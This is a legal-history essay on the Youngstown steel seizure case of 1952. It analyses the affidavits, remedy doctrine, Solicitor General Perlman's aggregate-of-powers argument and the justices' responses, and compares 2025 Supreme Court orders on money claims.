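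His decision was reasonable given the evidence he had. Walter Watson, a Youngstown vice-president, had sworn his affidavit on 8 April, before Sawyer had done anything with the mills, so it consisted mostly of predictions. Nobody had yet announced a change in wages.

Over the next two weeks, the government's own actions strengthened the companies' case. On 11 April Sawyer's department set up an office to run the industry, with a controller, a production division and a compliance division to check that the companies obeyed orders. The next day Sawyer promised not to change the terms of employment while the two sides were bargaining under John Steelman. The talks collapsed three days later. On 18 April Sawyer said he would consider the terms early the following week, and two days later he promised a raise on television. Pine wrote that the cases were now in a "materially different posture" from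 the one Holtzoff had seen.

### What a stoppage would do

The government filed affidavits from ten officials, which the Supreme Court later printed in its record of the case. Eight of the officials described how a strike would hurt the country. The other two were from the Wage Stabilization Board, whose chairman, Nathan Feinsinger, swore that the board's recommendations were fair.

The most important sworn statement came from Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense. He said that military equipment took 13.5 percent of the country's carbon steel, about a third of its alloy and stainless steel, and 84 percent of its "super alloy" steel. Ammunition took 35 percent of the national output of one type of steel, and 80 percent of that ammunition went to Korea. The army had substituted firepower for men, and for some weapons it had raised the number of rounds per gun by 60 percent over the Second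 World War. "We are holding the line with ammunition," he said, "and not with the lives of our troops." He called a prolonged stoppage of steel production "catastrophic."

Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was more careful. The Commission was building plants in South Carolina, Kentucky and Ohio to make material for atomic weapons, and its stocks of steel were unusually low. Dean thought that any interruption in deliveries was "likely" to delay the plants and that a long one would certainly cause a delay the builders could never make up.

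Henry Fowler, who ran the National Production Authority, which rationed steel, estimated that a strike would cut the supply of iron and steel by about 90 percent. He said that output of some ammunition would slow immediately and that a one-week stoppage could delay engines and turbines by a month. After eight weeks, he expected almost all production of weapons that used steel to stop. He admitted that he lacked complete figures for what manufacturers had in stock and that many could keep producing for a while.

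The later affidavits described a less dramatic emergency. The Secretary of the Interior discussed gas pipelines for the following winter. The head of the transport agency feared that farmers would have to leave grain on the ground for lack of warehouses. Sawyer's own affidavit, the longest of the ten, covered the steel cutting edges on road graders, an expressway in Chicago, and small planes for crop dusting. These problems were real but ordinary for a big strike.

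Sawyer's affidavit also made an awkward assumption. In estimating how many miles of highway a strike would delay, he treated it as probable that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission would get all the steel they required that quarter, and that everyone else would go short. If so, the soldiers in Korea were in less danger than Lovett had suggested. Fowler's figures point somewhere in between. In February the mills had shipped about 6.4 million tons, of which 936,000 went directly to the Defense Department and the Commission. A tenth of normal output would have been 640,000 tons, or about two-thirds of what the two agencies were using, and that is before counting stocks or asking whether the surviving mills made the right kinds of steel. A short strike therefore looks manageable for the military, and a long one does not. (The summer strike would put these forecasts to the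 test.)

The companies did not contest any of this evidence, and they had little need to. It proved that a strike would do harm, but an injunction would lead to a strike only if nobody used other means to prevent one.

### What the companies said they would lose

The companies claimed many injuries, some more convincing than others. Watson warned that Sawyer's agents would learn trade secrets and might leak them to competitors, that they had no particular reason to look after Youngstown's customers, and that people with no experience of steel would damage the plants. These fears made little sense once Sawyer had appointed each company's president to run it for the government, which left Youngstown's trade secrets with its own president.

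U.S. Steel made the point about management better in its complaint. The company accepted that the same people were still in their jobs and that Sawyer might not change anything soon. But it said these managers did not know how long he would stay, which of their decisions he might veto, or what would become of contracts they signed in the meantime. Lewis Parsons, a company vice-president, added that U.S. Steel could not carry out a building program worth many millions of dollars in these conditions. This injury was real and hard to value in money, but it would grow with time and was still small in late April.

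The companies' strongest argument concerned wages. John Stephens, U.S. Steel's chief negotiator, swore that in ten years of bargaining he had never offered to settle one issue unless the union settled all of them. A raise was the main thing the company could offer in return for what it wanted, such as keeping out the union shop. If Sawyer granted the raise, the union would get it without conceding anything and could keep demanding the rest. The company also could not take the raise back later. Stephens swore that U.S. Steel had not made a general cut in its wage scale in fifteen years.

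Herman Spoerer, Youngstown's director of industrial relations, said a lawsuit for money would not help the company. He argued that it could not recover the extra pay from its workers, and that Sawyer could not personally pay a judgment of that size because no cabinet secretary was rich enough. He also expected the government to make the companies accept the new wages as a condition of getting their mills back, as he believed it had done with the coal industry.

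The government's answer, the separate books that Sawyer had ordered, covered only the cost of the raise while he held the mills.

### U.S. Steel's smaller request

The strength of the wage evidence explains why Kiendl, for U.S. Steel, had asked Pine only for a wage freeze. The request was designed around the balance of equities. If Sawyer kept the mills, nobody was proposing to interrupt production, so Lovett's affidavit no longer counted against the company. That left the court to weigh the one injury that money could not repair against the government's wish to order a raise before anyone had ruled on its right to do so, and it is hard to see how the government could have won that comparison.

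Baldridge nevertheless opposed the freeze, and Pine refused it because of what it would have implied about the seizure. Pine also gave the more technical reason that a preliminary injunction should restore the situation that existed before the wrongful act, in this case the seizure.

Solicitor General Perlman reasonably replied in the Supreme Court that returning to the situation of 8 April would also bring back the strike. The mills were in private hands that day, and the workers were due to walk out at midnight.

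Kiendl's proposal did better with the justices. The U.S. Supreme Court's order of 3 May in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. Et Al. v. Sawyer* (1952) froze wages, giving U.S. Steel nearly what it had asked for nine days earlier. The Court had not yet formed a view of the seizure, so it had no reason to share Pine's discomfort.

### Money for an unlawful seizure

The weak point in the government's argument was its promise that the companies could collect money afterwards. Perlman relied on the Tucker Act, which lets people sue the United States over contracts and over property it has taken. He told the justices it was "highly probable, if not absolutely certain" that the act gave the companies a sufficient remedy. Large claims of this kind usually went to the Court of Claims in Washington, which awarded money but did not issue injunctions.

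The United States can be sued only with its consent, and the consent in the Tucker Act was limited. It covered takings by the government, but older cases treated a taking by an official without any authority as his own wrong, for which the government owed nothing. In *United States v. North American Transportation & Trading Co.* (1920), an army general had occupied a mining claim in Alaska for a military post. The Supreme Court held that the government became liable only when the Secretary of War, who had the power to take land, approved the occupation. *Hooe v. United States* (1910) was stricter. The owners of a building in Washington wanted extra rent for space that a federal agency had used, and they lost because Congress had not authorized the agency to pay it.

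Pine applied these cases and held that, because no law authorized the seizure, the companies could not recover on the theory that the government had impliedly agreed to pay them. He then considered the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government over wrongs that federal employees commit. The Act excluded claims that arise when an employee carries out a regulation, "whether or not" the regulation is valid. Pine thought this ruled out the companies' claim, since Sawyer had been carrying out the President's order.

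Whether money was an adequate remedy depended on whether the seizure was lawful, which was the question the government wanted Pine to avoid. The companies could claim compensation for a lawful seizure and had no right to an injunction against it, but they needed an injunction against an unlawful one because they might get no compensation for it.

The government had some precedent for arguing that the steel companies could recover compensation even if the seizure was unlawful. In *Pewee*, the Supreme Court had made it pay for the coal mine without considering whether Roosevelt had the power to seize it, and a passage in *Larson*, the surplus coal case, pointed towards recovery for some unlawful takings. Perlman also cited *Hurley v. Kincaid* (1932), in which a Louisiana landowner tried to stop a federal flood-control project that would put his land under water. The Court refused an injunction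 because he could sue for the value of what he lost. But Congress had authorized that project, so the landowner's right to payment was not in doubt, while the steel companies' was. Perlman could not have settled the matter by promising that the government would pay, because only Congress can consent to suits against the United States, and a Justice Department lawyer's promise would not have bound the Court of Claims.

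Perlman seems to have seen the danger, because he did not let the argument depend on the companies having a remedy. Even if they had none, he wrote, a court could not allow a catastrophe for the whole public to spare them a private injury that might be small. This position is consistent but much harsher, because it means the government could take an owner's property illegally, pay nothing for it, and still keep it if the country needed it badly enough.

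### A strike against a precedent

Pine doubted that he had to weigh the harms. Balancing makes sense when a judge does not yet know who is right and wants to limit the damage from guessing wrong. He had already decided that the seizure was illegal, and no evidence at trial could change that because the dispute was about law. He noted that the government, which wanted him to wait for a full hearing, had also opposed holding one quickly.

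Judge Pine also weighed the harms, in case he was wrong that he did not need to. The disaster described in the government's affidavits would happen only if the steelworkers struck despite the damage to the defense effort, the Taft-Hartley Act, which nobody had tried in this dispute, proved inadequate, and Congress did nothing. He was unwilling to assume all of this. He added that even the strike would do less harm than a "timorous judicial recognition" of unlimited executive power.

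The steelworkers disproved Pine's first point within fifteen minutes. His other two were sounder, since Truman could still have gone to court under Taft-Hartley on the afternoon of 29 April, and Congress was in session. Pine's reasoning shows that an injunction need not have led to a long strike, but not that there would be no strike. A careful judge might have delayed the order for a few days to give the President and Congress time to act. Pine refused to, and the Court of Appeals delayed it instead.

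Pine dealt only thinly with the companies' side. He found "as a fact" that their damage was irreparable and said he would not burden the opinion with the details. The affidavits of Stephens and Spoerer contained the evidence, and a paragraph on how a raise would upset the bargaining would have made the ruling much harder to attack. Pine also required each company to post $100 as security for any loss to the government if the injunction turned out to be a mistake.

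Perlman's main criticism was that Pine had reached the merits first and let his opinion of them influence how he balanced the harms. Perlman argued that a judge should weigh the harms before reaching the merits and, when asked to stop a public officer, should presume that the officer's actions are constitutional. He described Pine's approach accurately, but his own method would have favored the government, because the judge would have assumed that the President was probably right and then asked whether the country could do without the steel.

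He then argued that the same considerations also ruled out a permanent injunction. Until that point, a judge could have understood the government to be asking for time. On this view, a full trial would have changed nothing for the companies, because Sawyer would have kept possession of the mills even after a final judgment that the seizure was illegal.

### What Black and Frankfurter answered

Justice Black observed that the government had argued separately that there was no irreparable harm and that a legal remedy was available, but that the two arguments were nearly the same, since both rested largely on the claim that the Court of Claims would pay. He wrote that earlier decisions had "cast doubt" on that claim, citing the two that Pine had used, along with a passage in *Larson* that supported it. He did not settle the question, and did not need to, because government operation of working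 businesses was bound to cause losses that would be difficult or impossible to measure. He therefore found the constitutional question ready for decision and decided it.

Black was rightly more cautious than Pine here. Holding that the Court of Claims could never pay for an unauthorized seizure would have hurt the next owner who sought compensation. But his paragraph does not mention Perlman's strongest argument, that the harm to the public outweighed any harm to the companies, whatever remedy they had. He presumably thought, though he did not say, that a court which has found a seizure unconstitutional cannot leave it in place just because it is useful.

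Justice Frankfurter did address the point in his separate opinion, written while also joining Black's. He began, as the government wanted, with a trial judge's power to issue a preliminary injunction. He agreed that a judge should deny one if money would compensate the plaintiff or if a commanding public interest weighed against it. He also declined to adopt Pine's maxim about strikes and illegality, which he found too sweeping.

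Frankfurter answered that a president claims an extraordinary power only when he says that a great public interest requires it. If the damage to that interest were a reason for judges not to examine the power, they could never examine it. He concluded, with evident reluctance, that he had to consider whether the seizure order was legal. His answer is better than Pine's because it doesn't treat a wartime steel strike as a minor matter. It does leave open the possibility of a danger so immediate that a judge should rule against the government but delay the injunction, as the Court of Appeals had done for a few days.

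### Money claims since 2025

The argument that a plaintiff should seek money in another court has done much better recently. In *Department of Education v. California*, decided on 4 April 2025, eight states had sued because the department cancelled grants for training teachers, and a federal judge in Massachusetts had temporarily ordered it to keep paying. The Supreme Court suspended his order by five votes to four. The majority thought the judge probably lacked the power to make it, because the general law that allows suits against federal agencies does not let an ordinary trial court enforce a contractual obligation to pay money. The Tucker Act sends such claims to the Court of Federal Claims, the successor to the trial side of the old Court of Claims. The majority also saw little irreparable harm to the states, because they had said they could afford to keep the programs going, and they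 could recover the money later if they won.

The second order came that August, in a case about roughly $783 million in research grants that the National Institutes of Health had cancelled. The justices split five to four on two questions, with Justice Amy Coney Barrett in the majority both times. One majority let the cancellations stand for now, because a challenge to them belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. A different majority left in place the trial judge's ruling against the internal guidance behind the cancellations. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the researchers would have to sue in two courts and might not get full relief in either.

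The Court issued both 2025 orders on an emergency basis, without a full hearing, and neither overrules anything in *Youngstown*. The grant recipients wanted the government to keep paying them under agreements it had made, whereas the steel companies wanted Sawyer to leave property they already owned. Under *Land v. Dollar*, an owner in that position can ask an ordinary court to return the property itself. The 2025 orders also depend on which court may hear a claim, while Baldridge and Perlman had asked judges who plainly could hear the case to withhold an injunction.

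The orders would still help a government lawyer who could describe a dispute as one about a contract, for instance if officials cancelled a company's federal contracts to put pressure on it without touching its plants. The old difficulty about the money remedy also remains. Before 2025, some judges of the Court of Federal Claims had held that certain federal assistance agreements were not contracts they could enforce, because the government got nothing in return. A grant recipient whom the Supreme Court sends there may first have to argue that the court can award it money.

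## Perlman's aggregate-of-powers argument in the Supreme Court

Solicitor General Perlman had asked the justices to refuse the injunction without deciding the constitutional question. In case they did not agree, he spent about eighty pages of his May brief defending the seizure itself. Baldridge also signed the brief, though it abandoned much of what he had told Pine. Perlman argued the case on 12 and 13 May against John W. Davis, a former Solicitor General and the Democratic presidential candidate in 1924.

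### A question of means

Pine had asked Baldridge how far the emergency power went, and Perlman tried to make that question unnecessary. He wrote that judges should announce no constitutional rule broader than the facts require, and that these facts raised only a question about means. He thought Congress undoubtedly had the power to authorize exactly this seizure, so the Court had to decide only whether the President could use the same means, under his own powers, to avert "a crisis of this type."

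Perlman relied on three facts about the seizure on the night of 8 April. It was temporary, and Truman had told Congress the next morning that he wanted it to end soon. It responded to an emergency whose seriousness the companies had not disputed. Finally, Truman had acted in every one of his constitutional roles, as chief executive, commander in chief, head of foreign relations and executor of the laws, using what Perlman called "the sum of his powers." Under this aggregate-of-powers argument, several clauses of Article II together authorize what no single clause does. Perlman did not quite admit that no single clause was enough, since he also maintained that each was broad enough by itself.

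Baldridge had accepted that the power was unlimited if the emergency was great enough, that the Constitution did not limit the executive as it limited Congress, and that no court could review the President's finding of an emergency. On paper, Perlman gave up all three positions. He accepted the limits in the first ten amendments, including the duty to compensate the companies. With some hedging, he conceded that judges could ask whether the President's finding had a "substantial basis" in the facts. He also recognized that Congress could undo the President's action by law.

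Perlman kept the foundation of Baldridge's case, however. He still had no statute that authorized the seizure. Like Baldridge, he read the opening words of Article II as granting "all the executive powers of which the Government is capable," citing Theodore Roosevelt's autobiography. He argued that an emergency triggered this power and that the President chose the remedy, with judges allowing him wide discretion.

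Davis read Baldridge's answers aloud to the justices and called the new version "a mere gloss upon words." That was too harsh, because a president who must show a court some factual basis for an emergency is more restrained than one who does not. But the value of each concession depended on how Perlman would answer when the justices pressed him on it.

### Adding up Article II

Relying on the Commander-in-Chief Clause, Perlman argued that Truman had sent troops to Korea on his own constitutional authority, and that a president who may send an army must be able to keep it supplied. He cited the *Prize Cases*, in which the Court had upheld Lincoln's blockade, as an example of how much presidential action the clause could support.

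Davis replied that the clause gives the President a military power, which Congress limits at every point. Congress raises the army, pays for it and makes its rules. Even in the worst days of the Civil War, he said, nobody claimed that a president could draft men by his own order. The comparison is strong because an army needs soldiers at least as much as steel.

Perlman's use of the Take Care Clause was more original. Baldridge had cited the clause without saying which laws the seizure carried out, but Perlman listed many. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 committed the country to defending Europe, and Congress had followed it with the Mutual Defense Assistance Act of 1949 and the Mutual Security Act of 1951, which paid for arming the allies. Security pacts covered the Philippines, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. The Defense Production Act and the 1951 changes to the draft law were meant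 to build up American forces, and a Senate committee had described "a struggle for survival" in its report on the draft law. By Chief Justice Vinson's count, Congress had appropriated more than $130 billion for all this.

Perlman argued that treaties and statutes are both laws, so the President had to see that officials carried them out. The weapons they called for could not be built without steel, so he concluded that Truman's duty to execute them included a power to keep steel in production. *In re Neagle* supported him on one point, since the Court had held there that the duty to execute the laws extends beyond the literal words of statutes. Perlman also relied on *In re Debs*. Pine had agreed that a president could use all the nation's force to protect the mails, and Perlman thought the power to keep the mills running was just as clearly implied.

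The analogy is weak, however, because in both cases the President was protecting a federal activity from people who attacked or obstructed it, while the steel companies and their workers were in a lawful wage dispute. The argument could also justify seizures far beyond steel. Justice Douglas asked whether it would extend to everything that Congress had budgeted money to buy, including farm produce. Perlman said it would not, because only steel had to flow without interruption. That reason concerns how urgently the country needed steel and has nothing to do with executing the laws.

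Justice Hugo Black asked several times whether the government relied on any statute as the source of the power, or only on the Constitution. Perlman said that the power was in the Constitution, then that Congress had also provided authority, then that no statute specifically gave it. When Douglas asked for one law that justified the seizure, Perlman named the Defense Production Act, though he had conceded that Truman did not follow its procedures. He told Douglas he was relying on "every single law" that Congress had recently passed about the emergency, and Douglas said he was confused.

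The confusion came from using the statutes in two ways. They helped Perlman as evidence of what Congress wanted done, but they hurt him as sources of a power to seize, because the same Congress that ordered the weapons had also set out how a president could take property to make them. Davis stressed this in reviewing the seizure laws since 1916. Congress had granted the power several times, always with conditions and limits, and he inferred that Congress believed the power was its to grant.

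Perlman's best support for combining the clauses was that the Court had already accepted presidential powers that no single clause grants, such as serving as the country's sole representative to other nations and dismissing officials. In *Myers*, which concerned a postmaster's dismissal, the Court had relied on several clauses at once. Perlman also cited Washington's 1793 proclamation of neutrality and more than a hundred occasions on which presidents had used troops abroad without a declaration of war.

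These examples show that clauses can combine, but they concern foreign governments, the President's own subordinates, troops, and resistance to federal law, and none involved taking a citizen's property at home. Davis found ten categories of power in Article II, of which only the pardon and perhaps the power to receive ambassadors were free of any check. He argued that the President could not "proclaim a law, and then proceed to execute it." If no single clause includes a power to take a steel mill, it is hard to see how several together do, unless the first clause already gives the President every executive power, as Baldridge had argued and Perlman still maintained.

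### Earlier seizures as precedent

Perlman's second source of support was history, which he divided into what presidents had done, what members of Congress had said about it, and what courts had held. He began with Lincoln's seizure of the railroad to Annapolis, then turned to Smith & Wesson, a gun maker that Wilson's War Department took over in 1918 after the company refused to accept a labor board's decisions.

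Justice Felix Frankfurter pointed out that Wilson had a statute. Perlman agreed, but said that Wilson had not followed its procedure, and that Attorney General Francis Biddle had testified in 1944 that Wilson acted without statutory authority. Another witness at the same hearings had disagreed, and Perlman called the record vague.

Theodore Roosevelt was an awkward example for a different reason. He seriously considered seizing the Pennsylvania mines during the 1902 coal strike, but the strike ended before he did. Perlman disclosed in a footnote that Roosevelt's own Attorney General, Philander Knox, had advised him that he had no power to seize them. Knox's opinion counted for less than it might seem, because it relied largely on the view that a Pennsylvania coal strike was a local matter, which nobody could say about steel in 1952. Still, Roosevelt had the broadest theory of presidential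 power, and he was advised against acting on it.

Perlman's most useful precedents were Franklin Roosevelt's twelve seizures before the War Labor Disputes Act, which included an aircraft plant, a shipyard, a railroad and nearly all the coal mines. At argument Perlman said that three of them had rested on statutes, which left nine. Justice Tom Clark, the former Attorney General, mentioned a senator's report that someone in the Justice Department had attributed all of these seizures to section 9 of the 1940 draft law. Perlman said he did not know about that.

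Perlman then argued that Congress had agreed with the presidents about their power to seize property. In 1862 four senators had opposed the bill authorizing Lincoln to take railroads because they thought he already had the power and feared that a statute might limit it. In 1943 the Senate rejected an amendment ratifying Roosevelt's seizure of the coal mines, after two of his allies warned that ratifying it would suggest it had been illegal. Frankfurter gave some weight to the words of a committee chairman or a bill's sponsor and almost none to anyone else's. Perlman replied that Senator Connally, whom he was quoting, had been a chairman.

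Perlman cited fewer court decisions. One was *United States v. Russell*, in which the Court had accepted the wartime seizure of three Mississippi steamers on little more than the army quartermasters' word that they needed them. Perlman argued that his own evidence was far better. Davis said he was glad the government had cited the case, and read out its requirements. The danger had to be "immediate, imminent, and impending," and the need "extreme and imperative," with no other source of supply available. He accepted that a general could blow up a bridge, or empty a warehouse to feed a starving army, but denied that this covered a labor dispute in Pittsburgh.

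Perlman also discussed *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852). During the war with Mexico, an army officer had forced a trader to bring his wagons along on an invasion, and the enemy captured them. The Supreme Court said that an officer may take private property in an emergency, but it upheld a $90,000 verdict against this officer because the jury had found no emergency to justify the taking. Perlman could fairly cite the general statement, but the outcome contradicted Baldridge's argument, because a jury had reviewed and rejected the officer's judgment about the danger.

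The case with facts closest to the steel seizure arose in North Dakota in November 1919, when a strike stopped the coal mines as an early snowstorm and freezing weather arrived. The governor called out the militia and seized the mines. Judge Amidon, a federal trial judge, refused to stop him, writing that "rhetoric is a poor substitute for coal." Justice Robert Jackson immediately saw the difficulty that a state has general power over its own affairs, while the federal government has only the powers the Constitution delegates to it. An appeals court had also vacated Amidon's decision because the dispute was over.

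In his closing reply, Davis returned to *Little v. Barreme*, the ship-seizure case that Kiendl had cited to Pine, and read a passage from Chief Justice Marshall's opinion. Marshall thought that the President might have been able to order such seizures if Congress had said nothing, but that Congress had ruled out the President's method by specifying a different one. The passage therefore gave Perlman some basis for an unwritten power, but he still had to show that Congress had been silent about strikes.

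### Jackson's statement of 1941

Perlman relied most on the seizure of the North American Aviation plant in Inglewood, California. Roosevelt seized it on 9 June 1941 because a strike had stopped production for the armed forces. The country was rearming but not at war, and Perlman told the Court that no statute had authorized the seizure. Robert Jackson, who by 1952 was one of the justices, had defended it as Attorney General.

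Perlman had cited Jackson's statement in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, as reported in the next day's New York Times, and he quoted a long passage of it in the brief. Jackson had begun with the President's duty to execute the laws, which in 1941 directed him to equip a larger army and a stronger navy, to protect government property, and to carry out Lend-Lease, the program that supplied arms to Britain and its allies. Jackson said the President had the authority not only of each of these laws but of "the aggregate of all such laws," and wide discretion over methods. He added that the President, as commander in chief, should not let the armed forces become "paralyzed by failure to obtain supplies" that Congress had paid for.

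This is essentially the argument Perlman made eleven years later, including the word "aggregate." Biddle used the argument again in 1944 to advise Roosevelt that he could seize the retailer Montgomery Ward even without a statute.

When Perlman raised the North American seizure on the first day, Jackson interrupted him. According to the Supreme Court transcript, Jackson said he had looked up the case because he wondered how much of this "was laid at my door." He said North American had been working under direct contracts with the government, which owned the materials and goods in the plant. The strike, he said, was essentially against the government and involved Communists, and the owners had welcomed the seizure and never contested it. In the steel case, he saw a legitimate wage dispute and no government property.

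Perlman conceded the points about the contracts and the property. When he said that the government attributed much of its case to Jackson, Jackson replied, "Perhaps rightly," and explained, "I claimed everything, of course, like every other Attorney General does." Perlman then read the passage of Jackson's statement quoted in the brief. Jackson said that he agreed with it so far, "but you stop a little early." The statement went on to say that the situation at North American more nearly resembled an insurrection.

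Jackson also offered examples of Roosevelt's restraint. Before taking idle foreign ships in American ports, Roosevelt had waited for a law, which Congress quickly passed. In 1940 he had accepted advice that he could trade old destroyers to Britain but not small torpedo boats then under construction, because a statute barred their transfer. Perlman answered that Congress had expressly prohibited the transfer of the torpedo boats but not the seizure of the steel mills. The distinction was fair, and it brought the argument back to what Congress had meant by the Taft-Hartley Act.

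In his written opinion, Jackson repeated these distinctions and added that the 1940 draft law had authorized the seizure of plants that refused government orders, so taking North American was at least consistent with congressional policy. He also refused to treat an Attorney General's press statement as authority, even one he had made himself. Even if the case were a precedent, he wrote, "I should not bind present judicial judgment by earlier partisan advocacy."

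Jackson was right about the facts that set the North American seizure apart, and the owners' consent alone makes it a poor precedent, because a company that welcomes a seizure has no reason to challenge its legality. His point about the draft law is less persuasive. Perlman's brief quoted a congressman, Whittington, who told the House in 1941 that the Attorney General had never relied on that law and had claimed only the President's power as commander in chief. As Attorney General, Jackson had made a broad constitutional argument, and Perlman quoted it accurately as far as he went, but the justices had no obligation to adopt it.

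### The case against using Taft-Hartley

Perlman's brief gave three reasons why Truman had not sought an 80-day Taft-Hartley injunction. The first two, which Truman and the union had already given, were that it would have come too late and that its unfairness would have driven unions away from the Wage Stabilization Board. The third was that the union's 99-day postponement of the strike had already achieved in substance what the act provides.

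Perlman also made the new argument that Congress had created a second route for settling labor disputes, besides Taft-Hartley. Title V of the Defense Production Act, passed three years after Taft-Hartley, called for "effective procedures for the settlement of labor disputes" that affected defense. Truman had given that job to the Board, and Congress knew this when it renewed the law in 1951 and voted down proposals to take disputes away from it. Perlman concluded that Truman had chosen between two lawful routes in December, and that the companies had gone along with him. They sent members to the Board's panel, took part in its hearings, and objected only when they disliked the result.

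Davis answered each reason. He did not see how workers could earn an exemption from a law by postponing a strike. On delay, he cited injunctions obtained in four and five days. He saw little merit in the argument that it was now unfair to use a remedy the government had earlier declined to use. He agreed that Truman did not have to use Taft-Hartley, but argued that a president who has been given one weapon and makes a different one "only aggravates the claim of usurpation."

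Davis read the justices section 503 of Title V, which forbade any action under that title inconsistent with the Taft-Hartley Act. The title provided for voluntary conferences and gave the President no power to impose a settlement. This seems right, because taking part in hearings before a board that could only recommend terms did not mean the companies had agreed to let the government take their mills if they rejected its advice.

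Perlman's own material also weakened the idea that Truman's choice in December ruled out a Taft-Hartley injunction. He quoted a report in which a Senate subcommittee wrote that the President could pick one procedure, "or he may use both routes." The brief described a case in which Truman had used both. When copper and other metal workers refused to end a strike in August 1951, the Board sent the dispute back to him, and he obtained a Taft-Hartley injunction within a week. Perlman distinguished that case because the metal workers, unlike the steelworkers, had not postponed their strike. The postponement made an injunction against the steelworkers less fair but did not affect whether it was lawful.

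The justices kept returning to the Taft-Hartley Act. Justice Harold Burton asked whether Truman had lost the option of using it by sending the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board. Perlman said he had not, but later expressed "grave doubt" that Truman could go back to it. He said the union would fight an injunction and call a new board of inquiry a sham. He also told the Court that the seizure itself might prevent the government from getting an injunction while it held the mills, because the act dealt with disputes between workers and a private employer.

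Justice Sherman Minton, who ended up voting for the government, suggested that Congress had deliberately chosen collective bargaining in the Taft-Hartley Act "instead of seizing the property." Perlman had addressed this in the brief by quoting Senator Taft, who explained in 1947 that seizure should not be part of the act's machinery because, if it were a routine remedy, whichever side expected to gain from it would stop bargaining in earnest. Perlman read this as a rejection of routine seizures, which left room for rare ones.

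Taft's words allow that reading, but his reason applies equally to an unwritten power. If everyone knows that a president will take over any industry whose stoppage threatens defense, the side that expects to gain from a seizure has the same motive to hold out. The union could have learned this in 1952, when it had accepted terms that the companies rejected and Sawyer was about to order them into effect.

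### Whether Congress could overrule the President

The most important new limit on the President's power in Perlman's brief was the power of Congress "to undo what he has done." On the first day of argument, Perlman pointed out that Truman had invited Congress to act twice, and that more than a month had passed without a law. When Justice Stanley Reed asked how Congress could reject the seizure, Perlman said it could pass an act. Jackson then asked how Congress could do that if the President had independent authority under the Constitution, adding, "Don't you refute your own argument?"

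Perlman retreated, saying that Truman had promised to abide by whatever Congress did, so whether the President could constitutionally ignore Congress was not an issue. Vinson asked whether he conceded that Congress had any power to affect the President's action. "No, sir, I do not concede the power," Perlman answered. Later the same day he told the Court that there was "no question about the power of Congress."

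Either answer to whether Congress could forbid a seizure would have hurt Perlman's case. If it could, the companies could argue that it had already done so in 1947, when it voted down a seizure power and provided an injunction instead. If it could not, no one but the President could enforce a limit on his power, which was close to what Baldridge had told Pine. Perlman avoided choosing by relying on Truman's promise, but that promise bound only Truman. Even under the version in the brief, if the next president vetoed a bill to end a seizure, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

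Frankfurter asked what legal meaning the Court should find in a month of congressional silence. Perlman thought the justices could infer that Congress was content. Frankfurter said the Court had often refused to read inaction that way, and Burton and Jackson suggested that Congress was waiting for the lawsuit. Perlman himself mentioned that one house had broken the silence by approving a ban on spending money to carry out the seizure, though Vinson got him to agree that the ban did not apply to the current year.

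### Limits, and whether the country was at war

Jackson told Perlman that he could not see why any other commodity was not "just as vulnerable as steel." If the government could seize a business and raise its wages because the President had decided that the country required it, Jackson said, he did not know where the end of it was, and he supposed that this troubled Perlman too. Perlman replied, "Your Honor, the end of it is always in this Court."

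This was the opposite of what Baldridge had told Pine. Jackson did not think it was the Court's business to decide what was an emergency, and Frankfurter asked whether the justices were supposed to form their own judgment about steel production. Perlman said they should ask only whether the President had a reasonable basis for his judgment. Clark then reminded him that the brief referred to facts too secret to reveal. In a footnote, Perlman had quoted the Court's warning in a 1948 case about airline routes that it would be "intolerable" for judges to overturn decisions that rested on secret information.

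Perlman accepted judicial review but argued that judges could do very little of it. He could fairly reply that the sworn statements in this case gave them plenty to examine, and that courts often defer to officials on facts. But as Frankfurter said, the airline case concerned a power that the President undoubtedly had. Deferring to the President on when to use a power does not establish that the power exists. When Perlman said that the source of the power had to be considered in light of the circumstances, Frankfurter told him that "you do not derive the existence of a power from circumstances." Perlman agreed, and said that circumstances determined only whether the President could use it.

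Perlman had trouble explaining why steel was special. When Douglas and Jackson asked about wheat, clothing and flour, he said that steel went into 84 percent of everything produced for the war effort. He appears to have garbled Secretary Lovett's statement that military equipment took 84 percent of the country's "super alloy" steel. The brief also contained Biddle's opinion on Montgomery Ward, in which Biddle argued that a president may act even when a dispute first affects "essential civilian goods." Biddle had limited that claim to wartime, but Perlman cited it to support a power that he said also covered a national emergency. His argument was limited to steel only by the circumstances of April 1952, so a later president could make the same finding about something else.

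Late in his argument on 13 May, Perlman said that the companies had treated the case as a normal one even though the country was at war. Jackson asked whether Congress had not "specifically disclaimed this as war." He said it looked like war to him, but he wondered whether the Court could call it one "when the President says, No, it is not." Frankfurter pointed out that Perlman had told Douglas the previous day that he was not relying on the War Powers Act.

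The objection was slightly unfair. A lawyer can disclaim a statute and still rely on the President's constitutional role as commander in chief, which Truman's order had expressly invoked. In the brief, Perlman had accurately described the situation as not quite war "on a full modern scale" but surely not peace. But most of his precedents came from declared wars or the Civil War, while the administration had called the fighting in Korea a police action since 1950. Without a war, he needed a power that a president could also use in peacetime, which Baldridge had openly claimed.

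Perlman replied that the country was living under war conditions, regardless of what they were called. Vinson, who later relied on much of the same material in his dissent, helped him by noting that Roosevelt had seized plants before Pearl Harbor to prepare for war, and then told him that his time had expired.

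## Why six justices rejected the argument

Six justices agreed on 2 June 1952 that the seizure was illegal, and each wrote an opinion. Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court. Felix Frankfurter, William Douglas, Robert Jackson and Harold Burton joined it and added their own, while Tom Clark agreed only with the result. They had little precedent to guide them. Kauper (1952), in *The Steel Seizure Case*, noted that the Court had never before squarely faced the question of what a president may do about a domestic emergency without a statute. Adler (2002), in *The Steel Seizure Case and Inherent Presidential Power*, quotes William Rehnquist's later view that the precedents favored neither side, and that one might have expected Truman to win if they were evenly balanced.

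### Executive power and the duty to execute the laws

Perlman had read the opening words of Article II as a grant of every executive power the government has. Jackson answered, as John Wilson had before Pine, that if the first clause gave the President everything, the framers had no reason to add trifles such as the power to demand written opinions from department heads. Jackson thought the clause assigned to the President the powers that the rest of Article II describes. He also doubted that the generation that listed George III's abuses in the Declaration of Independence had wanted another executive like him. He was willing to read the listed powers generously but would not accept a power that no clause mentioned.

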